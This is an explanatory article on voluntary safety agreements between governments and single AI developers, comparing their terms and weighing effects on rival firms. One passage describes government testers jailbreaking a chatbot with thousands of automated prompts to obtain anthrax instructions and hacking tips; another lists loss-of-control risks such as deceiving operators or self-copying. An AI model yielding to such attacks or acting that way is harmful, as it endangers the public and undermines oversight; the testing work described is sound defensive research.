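# Safety agreements between governments and single AI developers, and their effect on rival developers

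## What a safety agreement with a single developer is

A bilateral safety agreement is an agreement on safety between one government body and one company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced the first two in the United States on 29 August 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body, had signed separately with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with each company on research into measuring and reducing the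 risks.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no such agreement. (Official statements of late 2026 list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as SpaceX.) All four were competing with OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Three of the four signed in May 2026, about twenty months later. Testing bodies and ministries in other countries, especially Britain, have also made agreements with one developer at a time.

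People disagree about how such an agreement affects rival developers. It might lead them to sign agreements too, but it might also give the signatory an advantage over them or give politicians a reason to delay binding law.

### How it differs from a law, a licence, a purchase or a pledge

A bilateral safety agreement covers only the company that chose to sign it, while a law covers every company within its scope, whether or not they agree to it. California's SB 53, for example, created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models, although *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the law covers only reporting and gives nobody authority over a release.

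Under a licensing system, the government would decide whether a model could be released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses licensing as one of several ways to secure compliance, alongside voluntary self-regulation and regulators who can impose penalties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a version in which independent testers examine a model and a regulator then decides whether to authorise its deployment. If the results are not good enough, the regulator can make the company run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. Under a typical bilateral agreement, the company could release the model despite equally poor results.

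Safety agreements are harder to separate from procurement, because governments like to put safety and business into one document. In July 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed an MOU with OpenAI. The text, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), mostly concerns the use of AI in public services and business, and new computing infrastructure. Only one of its four sections, on understanding and mitigating security risks, makes it a safety agreement. The MOU is not a purchase either, since the parties called it "voluntary, not legally binding" and kept it separate from future procurement decisions. Ministers could therefore still accept a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one, as Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* remarked.

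Some pledges cover many firms at once. By August 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had accepted voluntary safety commitments from the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the September accord) alongside President Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

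Every signatory to a pledge like that accepts the same text, and anyone can read it. A bilateral agreement has its own date, its own wording and possibly its own terms, and a competitor may not know exactly what it is missing. But a bilateral agreement can go further than a pledge. In FedScoop's comparison, the main difference between the 2024 agreements and the earlier commitments was that the agreements let government staff examine the models themselves.

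A bilateral safety agreement does not have to be legally binding, and most so far are not. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American MOUs as non-binding, and ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* noted that this is standard for an MOU. A contract enforceable in court would also qualify if it were between one government body and one developer.

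### Who signs for the government

The word "regulator" seldom fits these deals, though it comes up often in discussion of them. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) draws a useful comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. An AI testing institute also runs tests and may publish the results, but it cannot set requirements, and it normally cannot even make a company hand over its model for testing.

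The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will take no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations will not certify any system as safe. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers. They saw advantages in this, because a body without such powers can stay small and expert and avoid much of the bureaucracy and political friction of deciding what companies may do. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it regulates the AI market as well.

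The weakness of the British position became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access beforehand. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts reports from later that month that the White House had asked the two companies to hold back further models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue but conceded that a country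 relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The agreements are legally voluntary, but the prospect of tougher enforcement or new laws may still influence a company's decision to sign. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses may invite tougher enforcement later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) observed that the 2024 agreements came during a growing push to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, including a controversial bill in California.

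The American institute has had three names. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he criticized "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and directed the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is the most convenient label for the whole period because it was the body's name for most of the time since the first agreements.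 The 2025 statement and the agency's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, both direct it, in almost the same words, to establish voluntary agreements with private developers.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials (UK AISI). In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name was closer to what people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. The change also brought a new team on criminal misuse. The UK government announced the team in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a new agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities.

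UK AISI has far more resources than CAISI. It has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. In November 2026, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that signs with CAISI is therefore increasingly dealing with the White House as well.

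### What pre-deployment evaluation involves

At the centre of most of these agreements is pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before its public release. The British institute's founding paper set out four things to look for:

- capabilities that would help someone misuse the model, for example to mount a cyberattack or make a weapon;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs;
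- weaknesses in the safeguards around the model;
- signs that people could lose control of it, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Work on capabilities and work on safeguards require rather different methods. To find out what a model can do, testers set it hard tasks. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and UK AISI found that the models could finish it much faster. Safeguards interfere with these tests because a refusal gives testers little information about a model's capabilities. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

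Testers check a model's safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them. The New York Times watched four British experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

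Most of this requires the developer's cooperation. Before release, the model runs on computers that the company controls, and the version without safeguards may never leave them. Open-weight models are an exception, because once their trained parameters are published, anyone can download and run them without the maker's permission. CAISI has evaluated two such models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But once the parameters are public, it is too late to fix a dangerous model before it spreads. For a closed model, an outsider without an agreement has to wait for the release and can then test only the public version.

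The British founding paper also argued for government testing because outsiders could not verify the results of companies' own tests, and because tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Even with early access, UK AISI's researchers do not learn how companies trained the leading models, The New York Times reported. The founding paper also warned that an evaluation may not reveal the full extent of what a model can do.

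### What each side gains, and why competitors care

The government mainly gains knowledge. Ministers in London wrote that their institute aimed to "minimise surprise", and an official who sees a model weeks before the public does has some time to warn hospitals or banks about it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Its staff also learn how to test models by working on the best systems, which would be hard with public products alone.

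The developer benefits from having skilled people attack its product before criminals do. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that breaks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company signed in 2024 because the institute's expertise would help it identify and mitigate risks. A company can also hire private testers. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the firms that tested its Gemini 3 model when the company had no agreement with CAISI. But private firms normally cannot supply classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, or the credibility of a government's involvement.

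Winning a government's goodwill is a more likely motive than companies admit, but it is hard to prove. Engadget suggested that OpenAI, in its 2025 deal with Britain, might hope for friendlier policy from officials who had come to depend on its tools. Engadget inferred this from OpenAI's interests. That deal was mostly about economic growth, so the inference is weaker for an agreement that covers only testing.

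A safety agreement with one developer can also affect its competitors. CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for the industry on testing, and it helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards. A company that works with its staff from the start has a better chance of influencing tests that others will face later. The British founding paper said that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what AI companies can tell each other, and proposed the institute as a trusted intermediary. A holdout, meaning a developer that has not signed an agreement its main competitors have signed, might learn less from the institute. Araujo and colleagues also report criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality. If so, the companies closest to the institutes would presumably benefit most.

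But signing places burdens on a developer that rivals who don't sign avoid. The signatory has to spend staff time on the tests and give the testers an unreleased product, sometimes with its protections removed. If the testers find something serious, the signatory has to choose between delaying the release and going ahead with a decision it may later have to defend.

These incentives point in opposite directions, so the effect on rivals has to be determined from evidence. The first question is whether rivals also sign, and why. Their reasons can't be inferred from a signature alone, since a company may have been following a competitor, yielding to the government or reacting to a scare about what the newest models can do. The second is whether later signatories get the same terms as the first, or an early signatory keeps some privilege. The third is whether signing changes what any developer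 does with a model it has already built and wants to sell.

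## What the agreements say

NIST has announced safety agreements with five competing American developers but has not published the texts. The public record is mainly two short press releases, from August 2024 and 5 May 2026, and some remarks by the companies. Britain and Australia have published full memoranda online, so a rival can read all of Anthropic's agreement with the Australian government but can learn only part of what its agreement with the American government contains.

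### The American agreements

The 2024 MOUs cover "major new models" before and after release, but NIST did not explain which models count as major. Developers often release smaller, cheaper or updated versions of their models, and a company could argue that many of these fall outside the agreement. NIST also did not say how many days before release access would begin, so giving access the night before a launch would fit the announced wording as well as giving it two months earlier.

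The US institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. According to UK AISI, the two institutes had already agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. A developer that signed with the US institute in 2024 could therefore expect British testers to be involved too.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identified these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who described both as ongoing and said that they "reflect updated MOUs". The unpublished original texts are therefore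 out of date. A Romanian news report, Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (2026), said that US authorities did not disclose what they had changed.

NIST's 2026 press release mentions testing in classified environments, which its 2024 release did not. Such testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that they could not bring to a company's office. NIST also said that evaluators from across the government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore be showing its model to much of the national security establishment. The White House may learn of the results too, since CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to an office there,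 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

NIST says developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards for CAISI's tests, but the agreements may not require them to. If the choice is left to the company, one developer could give CAISI a model without safeguards while another provides something close to the public version. CAISI would learn much less about the second model, and outsiders would have no way to know which kind of model each developer had provided.

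The stated purpose has also shifted. In 2024 NIST presented the agreements as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI. In 2026 it said one of their purposes was to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", and it did not mention UK AISI. An omission from a press release is weak evidence of what a contract or memorandum says, but this one fits the White House's request in September that US authorities examine new models before the British testers do. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official quoted by ITPro described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

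Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives a fairly detailed account of the company's agreement. It describes joint work with CAISI and NIST on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. The partners will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing safety, security and robustness. The post also mentions testing Microsoft's own frontier models, but gives no timetable and does not specify whether the tests come before release.

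Several terms that would matter to a competitor are not public: how long the agreements last, how a company leaves, what CAISI must keep secret, what it may publish and whether it promises to treat other firms equally. Tom's Hardware describes the evaluations as voluntary, so a developer can presumably stop taking part when it likes, though it may have to give notice.

The Intercept (2026) examined contract documents from a separate Pentagon prototyping project with four AI developers and found an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements. The companies had agreed to provide their best language models and also to inform the department's AI strategy, which went well beyond selling software. These were military contracts, so they don't show what is in CAISI's agreements, but they are a good reason not to treat a short press release as a full list of terms.

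Freedom-of-information law might eventually produce the CAISI texts, but a recent attempt to get related documents is discouraging. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the August framework, a later set of government rules for reviewing models before release, which is also unpublished. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the first result as 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

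### The British memoranda

DSIT, UK AISI's parent ministry, signed three MOUs in 2025 and published all of them. Each covers safety in one section or less, and the safety promises became firmer over the year.

Anthropic signed first, on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one bullet point on safety, under which the two sides will "continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and mitigate those risks. Anthropic does not promise in the memorandum to hand over a model before or after release. Most of the text concerns public services, scientific research, infrastructure and support for start-ups, and Anthropic's announcement of the signing also focused on public services.

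OpenAI's MOU followed in July. Its section on technical exchange commits the parties to collaborate on understanding and mitigating risks, but it says only that this work "may include" specific activities. The UK government lists these as joint safety research, work on safeguards and a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. OpenAI (2025) presented the deal as a partnership for economic growth. The MOU is slightly more detailed than Anthropic's but doesn't commit OpenAI to providing any more access.

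Google DeepMind's MOU, published on 11 December, is the only one of the three with a term on access to models. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", which could mean access before public release, access ahead of other outside testers, or quick attention from Google's engineers. The company will also exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks.

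This document also includes several terms that neither of the two earlier MOUs contains. It names Google LLC, the American company, as the party, and it runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. Neither side makes a financial commitment or has to pursue a commercial deal. Shared data must comply with privacy law, and any processing of personal data needs a separate agreement.

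UK AISI and Google DeepMind have a separate research MOU, which AISI announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. It provides for shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated collaboration between the two teams. The first topics are AI's effect on economic activity and monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AISI has published a summary of the agreement but not its terms.

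AISI and Microsoft announced a partnership in May 2026. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the partners will develop methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and checking safeguards, and will examine how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The announcement is only a few sentences long and gives no duration or rules on publication. It also does not mention early access to Microsoft's models.

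These documents are a poor guide to the testing that takes place in Britain. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access to their models, along with non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither company's MOU promises anything of the kind. Google DeepMind worked with the institute for about two years, including on model testing, before it had a published agreement with DSIT. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025), a copy of a minister's written answer, describes this work as voluntary collaboration with developers.

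The working terms must therefore be set out elsewhere. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted by ITPro in September 2026, UK AISI director Henry de Zoete referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Those arrangements are not public, but they mean that a company without a British MOU may still allow British testing. The number of MOUs signed with DSIT therefore does not show how many developers give the testers access.

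The MOUs also give Britain little to rely on when a company withholds a model. Anthropic did not breach its MOU when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British testing, because the MOU contained no term on access. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, though it had no published duty to do so either. Even a clear promise of access might not have held under pressure from the US government. Earlier that year, according to Business Standard, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

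In March 2026 a British member of parliament asked whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. The government's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (2026), referred to the published texts and named some projects but gave no target or deadline.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Industry Minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed Australia's MOU on 1 April 2026. The published text has five numbered parts and a closing statement on its legal nature (Australian Government, 2026).

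In Part 1, which is introductory, both parties take a positive view of AI's effect on growth, science and public services (clause 1.1) and consider Australia well placed to shape AI's development in the region (1.2). In clause 1.3, Anthropic commits to upholding Australia's laws and values to keep its "social licence for investment", meaning public acceptance of its business there. The company has to obey the law anyway, and the text does not define the values. Clause 1.4 introduces the areas in which the parties "intend to cooperate".

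Clause 2.1, the main safety term, provides for technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. It does not mention handing over a model, testing one or reporting the results, so Anthropic could satisfy it with a series of briefings. Under clause 2.2, the company will explore a larger presence in Australia and research with local universities, including on AI safety.

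The Australian institute was in a weak position to ask for more. The government was still setting it up almost two months later, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The overview also describes an MOU between Australia and Britain, which aim to share information on AI capabilities and good testing practice. Australia may therefore learn some of what it knows about frontier models from Britain.

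Part 3 is about economics. Clause 3.1 provides for using Anthropic's Economic Index, data on how people use its models, to study the effects of AI on mining and other natural resources, farming, healthcare and finance. In clause 3.2 Anthropic recognises that Australia needs more energy and transmission, preferably from firmed renewables, which means wind or solar power with backup for when output drops. In clause 3.3 Anthropic says it "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres. This is one of the firmest promises in the MOU, but it concerns buildings and power supply, not how Anthropic releases a model.

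Part 4 has one clause, on forecasting the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in the region. Part 5 covers support for start-ups, education and skills (5.1); steps towards giving local industry and researchers access to Anthropic's infrastructure (5.2); and possible work with the Australian public service (5.3). Clause 5.3 includes "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", but sets no standard for judging whether they do.

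In the closing statement, the parties say they do not intend the MOU to have legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grant programmes or regulatory decisions, and the government remains free to have similar dealings with anyone else. The MOU also commits neither side to future arrangements, although they may make separate ones on particular subjects, which would allow a later agreement on testing.

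In its explanation of the MOU, the Australian Government called it the first arrangement under its National AI Plan and said it was open to exploring similar ones with other leading companies. A competitor could therefore ask for a comparable deal, though the government had not promised to grant one.

### The main terms compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means the agreement's text is not public, so it may contain the term. "None" means the text is public and does not contain the term.

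| Agreement | Full text public | Legal force | Access to models | Duration | Equal treatment of other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | No | Non-binding MOUs | Major new models, before and after release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026, plus the updated OpenAI and Anthropic MOUs | No | Voluntary | Before and after release; classified testing possible; safeguards often reduced | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
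| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | Not binding | None; research collaboration continues | None | Leaves future procurement open |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | Not binding | None; possible information-sharing programme | None | Leaves future procurement open |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | Not binding | "Priority technical access", with no timing | 36 months | No advantage or disadvantage in competitive processes |
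| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes | No legal effect | None; technical exchanges | None | No preference in procurement, grants or regulation; government may deal with others |
| UK AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; joint research on evaluations and safeguards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of the four public texts includes an exit clause, requires publication of test results, or protects the technical secrets that a company shares. The lack of an exit clause matters least, because the agreements are not binding and either party can leave.

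### Terms that could affect competitors

An equal-treatment clause states that the signatory gets no preference or that other companies may have the same arrangement. The Australian version is the broadest and the only one that mentions regulatory decisions, where a rival might most fear that the signatory would be treated more leniently. Google DeepMind's MOU covers competitive processes, such as bidding for a government contract. The British MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI contain just one sentence on equal treatment, which states that signing does not prejudice future procurement decisions.

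None of these clauses gives rival developers any rights. Trade treaties sometimes contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a country that grants better terms to one partner to extend them to the others. An AI company that wants Anthropic's terms in Australia has no such clause to invoke. If it suspects that a government is favouring a signatory, it would have to rely on ordinary procurement or administrative law, because the MOU has no legal force.

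A signatory can also gain business without any formal preference. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's main website. Anthropic wrote that the project "builds on" the February 2025 MOU and that it had been working with DSIT since the signing on how to bring AI into public services. The minister who answered the March 2026 question about deliverables named the same project and OpenAI's work for the Ministry of Justice. A company that has spent months discussing a service with officials knows what they want, which could help it in a competition even if the officials judge every bid fairly.

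The minister was asked only about companies with MOUs, so the answer cannot show whether other companies did worse, or whether Anthropic won the work because it had signed. Still, DSIT seems to have seen that an MOU could give its signatory an advantage, or at least to have drafted more carefully by the end of the year. Google DeepMind's MOU states that there is no intention to create an organisational conflict of interest, which could arise if a company helped to design a project and then bid for it. The risk was a practical one, because the same MOU provides for the company to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer.

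An equal-treatment clause about procurement would not limit a signatory's influence over testing. If CAISI later tests other companies' models with the datasets and workflows that Microsoft is helping to develop, Microsoft will know the tests better than its competitors do. Publishing the methods would reduce this advantage, because any developer could then use them, including one that has not signed an agreement. Microsoft has promised to share what it learns, and UK AISI intends to share the results of the research it does with Google DeepMind.

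The dates on which testers get access could affect competition more directly. If an agreement required a developer to hand over each model 30 days before release, a signatory with a finished model would have to wait a month unless the testing ran alongside its own final checks. A rival that had not signed could use that month to launch first. None of the public texts sets such a period, and NIST has not announced one for the CAISI agreements. Under the published terms, signing need not delay a launch, so rivals have little reason to refuse to sign in order to launch sooner.

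The order in which governments test could still delay a release. If US authorities must finish before UK AISI can begin, a company that wants both sets of results before release has to allow time for two consecutive rounds of testing. It could avoid the delay by skipping the British round. A developer whose models US officials do not ask to see first would not face this choice.

Secrecy makes this hard for competitors to judge. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The government declined to give "a running commentary" on models or access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company deciding how much to share therefore cannot find out from the government what its rivals share,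 and its rivals and customers may never know if it holds back.

There is a good case for some of that secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given UK AISI details of their safeguards, and each would want to keep those details from the other and from criminals. But that reason applies much less to the fact that a company provided a model. Governments could publish which developers gave access, and how many days before release, while keeping the details of the models and safeguards secret.

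## The case that one agreement brings other developers in

American officials presented each round of agreements as part of a wider effort. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, said in NIST's announcement that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "just the start". A month earlier, at a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she had said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with her institute on tests. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would help the centre "scale our work".

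Kelly and Fall were describing growth, and neither said that one company's signature would cause another's. That claim comes mostly from developers, especially Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the idea a "race to the top". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 interview, he described it as pushing other developers to do the right thing by setting an example. He thinks it works because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor."

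Amodei's main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic gave this work to one of its early teams and published the results, although the research had no commercial use for years. Other companies then started similar teams. Amodei said the research inspired some of them, while others worried about looking less responsible. Anthropic lost an advantage over its competitors as a result, so it had to find something new that they weren't doing. He mentioned the agreements with the American and British institutes in the same interview, but only as one step in preparing a model for release.

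Other executives came closer to saying this about the agreements themselves. Anthropic's Jack Clark told FedScoop that the company's work with the US institute was "setting new benchmarks for safe and trustworthy AI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Jackson he hoped it would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on".

Anthropic's best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of developers' own safety frameworks, rather than of agreements with governments. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers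 to publish such frameworks. In The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had "often caused the other companies to follow us", though "not always".

The timing fits, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was the cause. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that regulatory pressure on all the companies could also explain why their frameworks look alike. A safety framework binds a company less than a testing agreement does, because the company writes it alone and can change it later, so rivals could easily copy the framework and still refuse the agreement.

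Some policy researchers also expect companies to influence each other, though not always for the better. When Anthropic loosened its RSP in February 2026, the research group GovAI predicted that the change would affect what other companies did next. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI hoped they would copy the new public reports on risk, but worried they would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If GovAI is right, a signatory that quietly stopped giving testers access could also lead others to do the same.

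Anthropic itself now thinks that leading by example has limits. It concluded in a review that the strongest safeguards might be impossible to achieve without collective action. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent this kind of policy and led its rewriting at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it isn't good to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't. The race to the top is therefore most plausible for measures that place little burden on a company. That helps the case for testing agreements, since signing one need not delay a launch.

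### Four ways an agreement could spread

The first developers to sign had to settle with the government which models to cover, what access to give and what to keep secret. Later developers can use those agreements as a template, so their negotiations should take less work. NIST said that the 2026 agreements "build on" the earlier ones and are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, which should also reduce the need to renegotiate. A company may also save effort when it signs with more than one country. Microsoft, for example, announced its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI on the same day.

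American state laws have spread in a similar way. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California set the core disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt the approach, and Illinois added independent verification. He also wants "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing, because companies were already going through federal tests before the government had finished its framework.

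But a template only makes signing easier, and a company still needs a reason to sign. The American texts are also secret, so a rival can't use them to prepare before it approaches CAISI.

Before August 2024, no American developer had an agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, so none stood out for lacking one. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, a journalist or a senator could ask Google why it hadn't.

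An industry letter from July 2026 shows how quickly this kind of pressure can work, although the letter opposed restrictions on open-weight models and was not about safety testing. Its backers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. According to Quartz (2026), Google and OpenAI initially didn't sign but added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic also came under pressure but refused. The public list of names therefore persuaded two companies within days but not a third, even though signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company.

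This kind of pressure depends on people knowing who has signed. NIST names its signatories, but a company that refuses UK AISI early access may face no embarrassment, because the British government keeps refusals confidential. A company that hasn't signed can also cite other testing, as Google DeepMind could with its testing in Britain before it signed with CAISI.

**Demands from customers and staff.** At the 2024 event, the host, Gregory Allen, imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the US institute's guidance on misuse and then asking Google or Microsoft, "are you doing this?" Kelly agreed that the guidance could have this effect. A bank could also ask whether a government institute had tested the model it was about to buy, and a supplier would find it awkward to say no if its competitors could say yes.

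Amodei described a similar effect in hiring. When recruits say that interpretability drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A testing agreement probably attracts recruits less strongly, since it changes the daily work of few researchers.

Consumers sometimes reward a company for a public stand. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But that dispute was national news, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer signed an MOU with a standards agency.

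**Government pressure on the last firm outside.** At first, officials have to persuade every developer. Once most have signed, officials can concentrate on the one that hasn't, and that company can no longer claim the terms are unworkable. The government is also a large customer. Kelly noted that it was a potential buyer of AI systems and that the institute's guidance would help buyers know what to ask. She was talking about informed purchasing, which is much milder than threatening to withhold a contract. An official would probably make such a threat in private, so this mechanism is hard to observe from outside.

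### The economics of signing under threat

A template makes it easier to sign, while the other three mechanisms make it harder to refuse. Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy, where governments made hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters from the early 1990s. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that both know legislation may follow if they fail to agree. Their journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), became a common starting point for later models.

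Segerson and Miceli found that when a regulator negotiates with only one firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm would rather accept a moderate cost than risk a larger one, and the regulator gets some reduction in pollution without waiting for a law that may never pass. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. By the same logic, a government with little prospect of passing an AI law should expect a developer to agree to little.

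For an AI developer, the basic rule is to sign if:

*cost of the agreement < (chance of a mandate × cost of the mandate) + cost of being a holdout*

A mandate here means a binding law. Adding the disadvantages of being a holdout extends the model to cover lost customers, lost recruits and trouble with officials.

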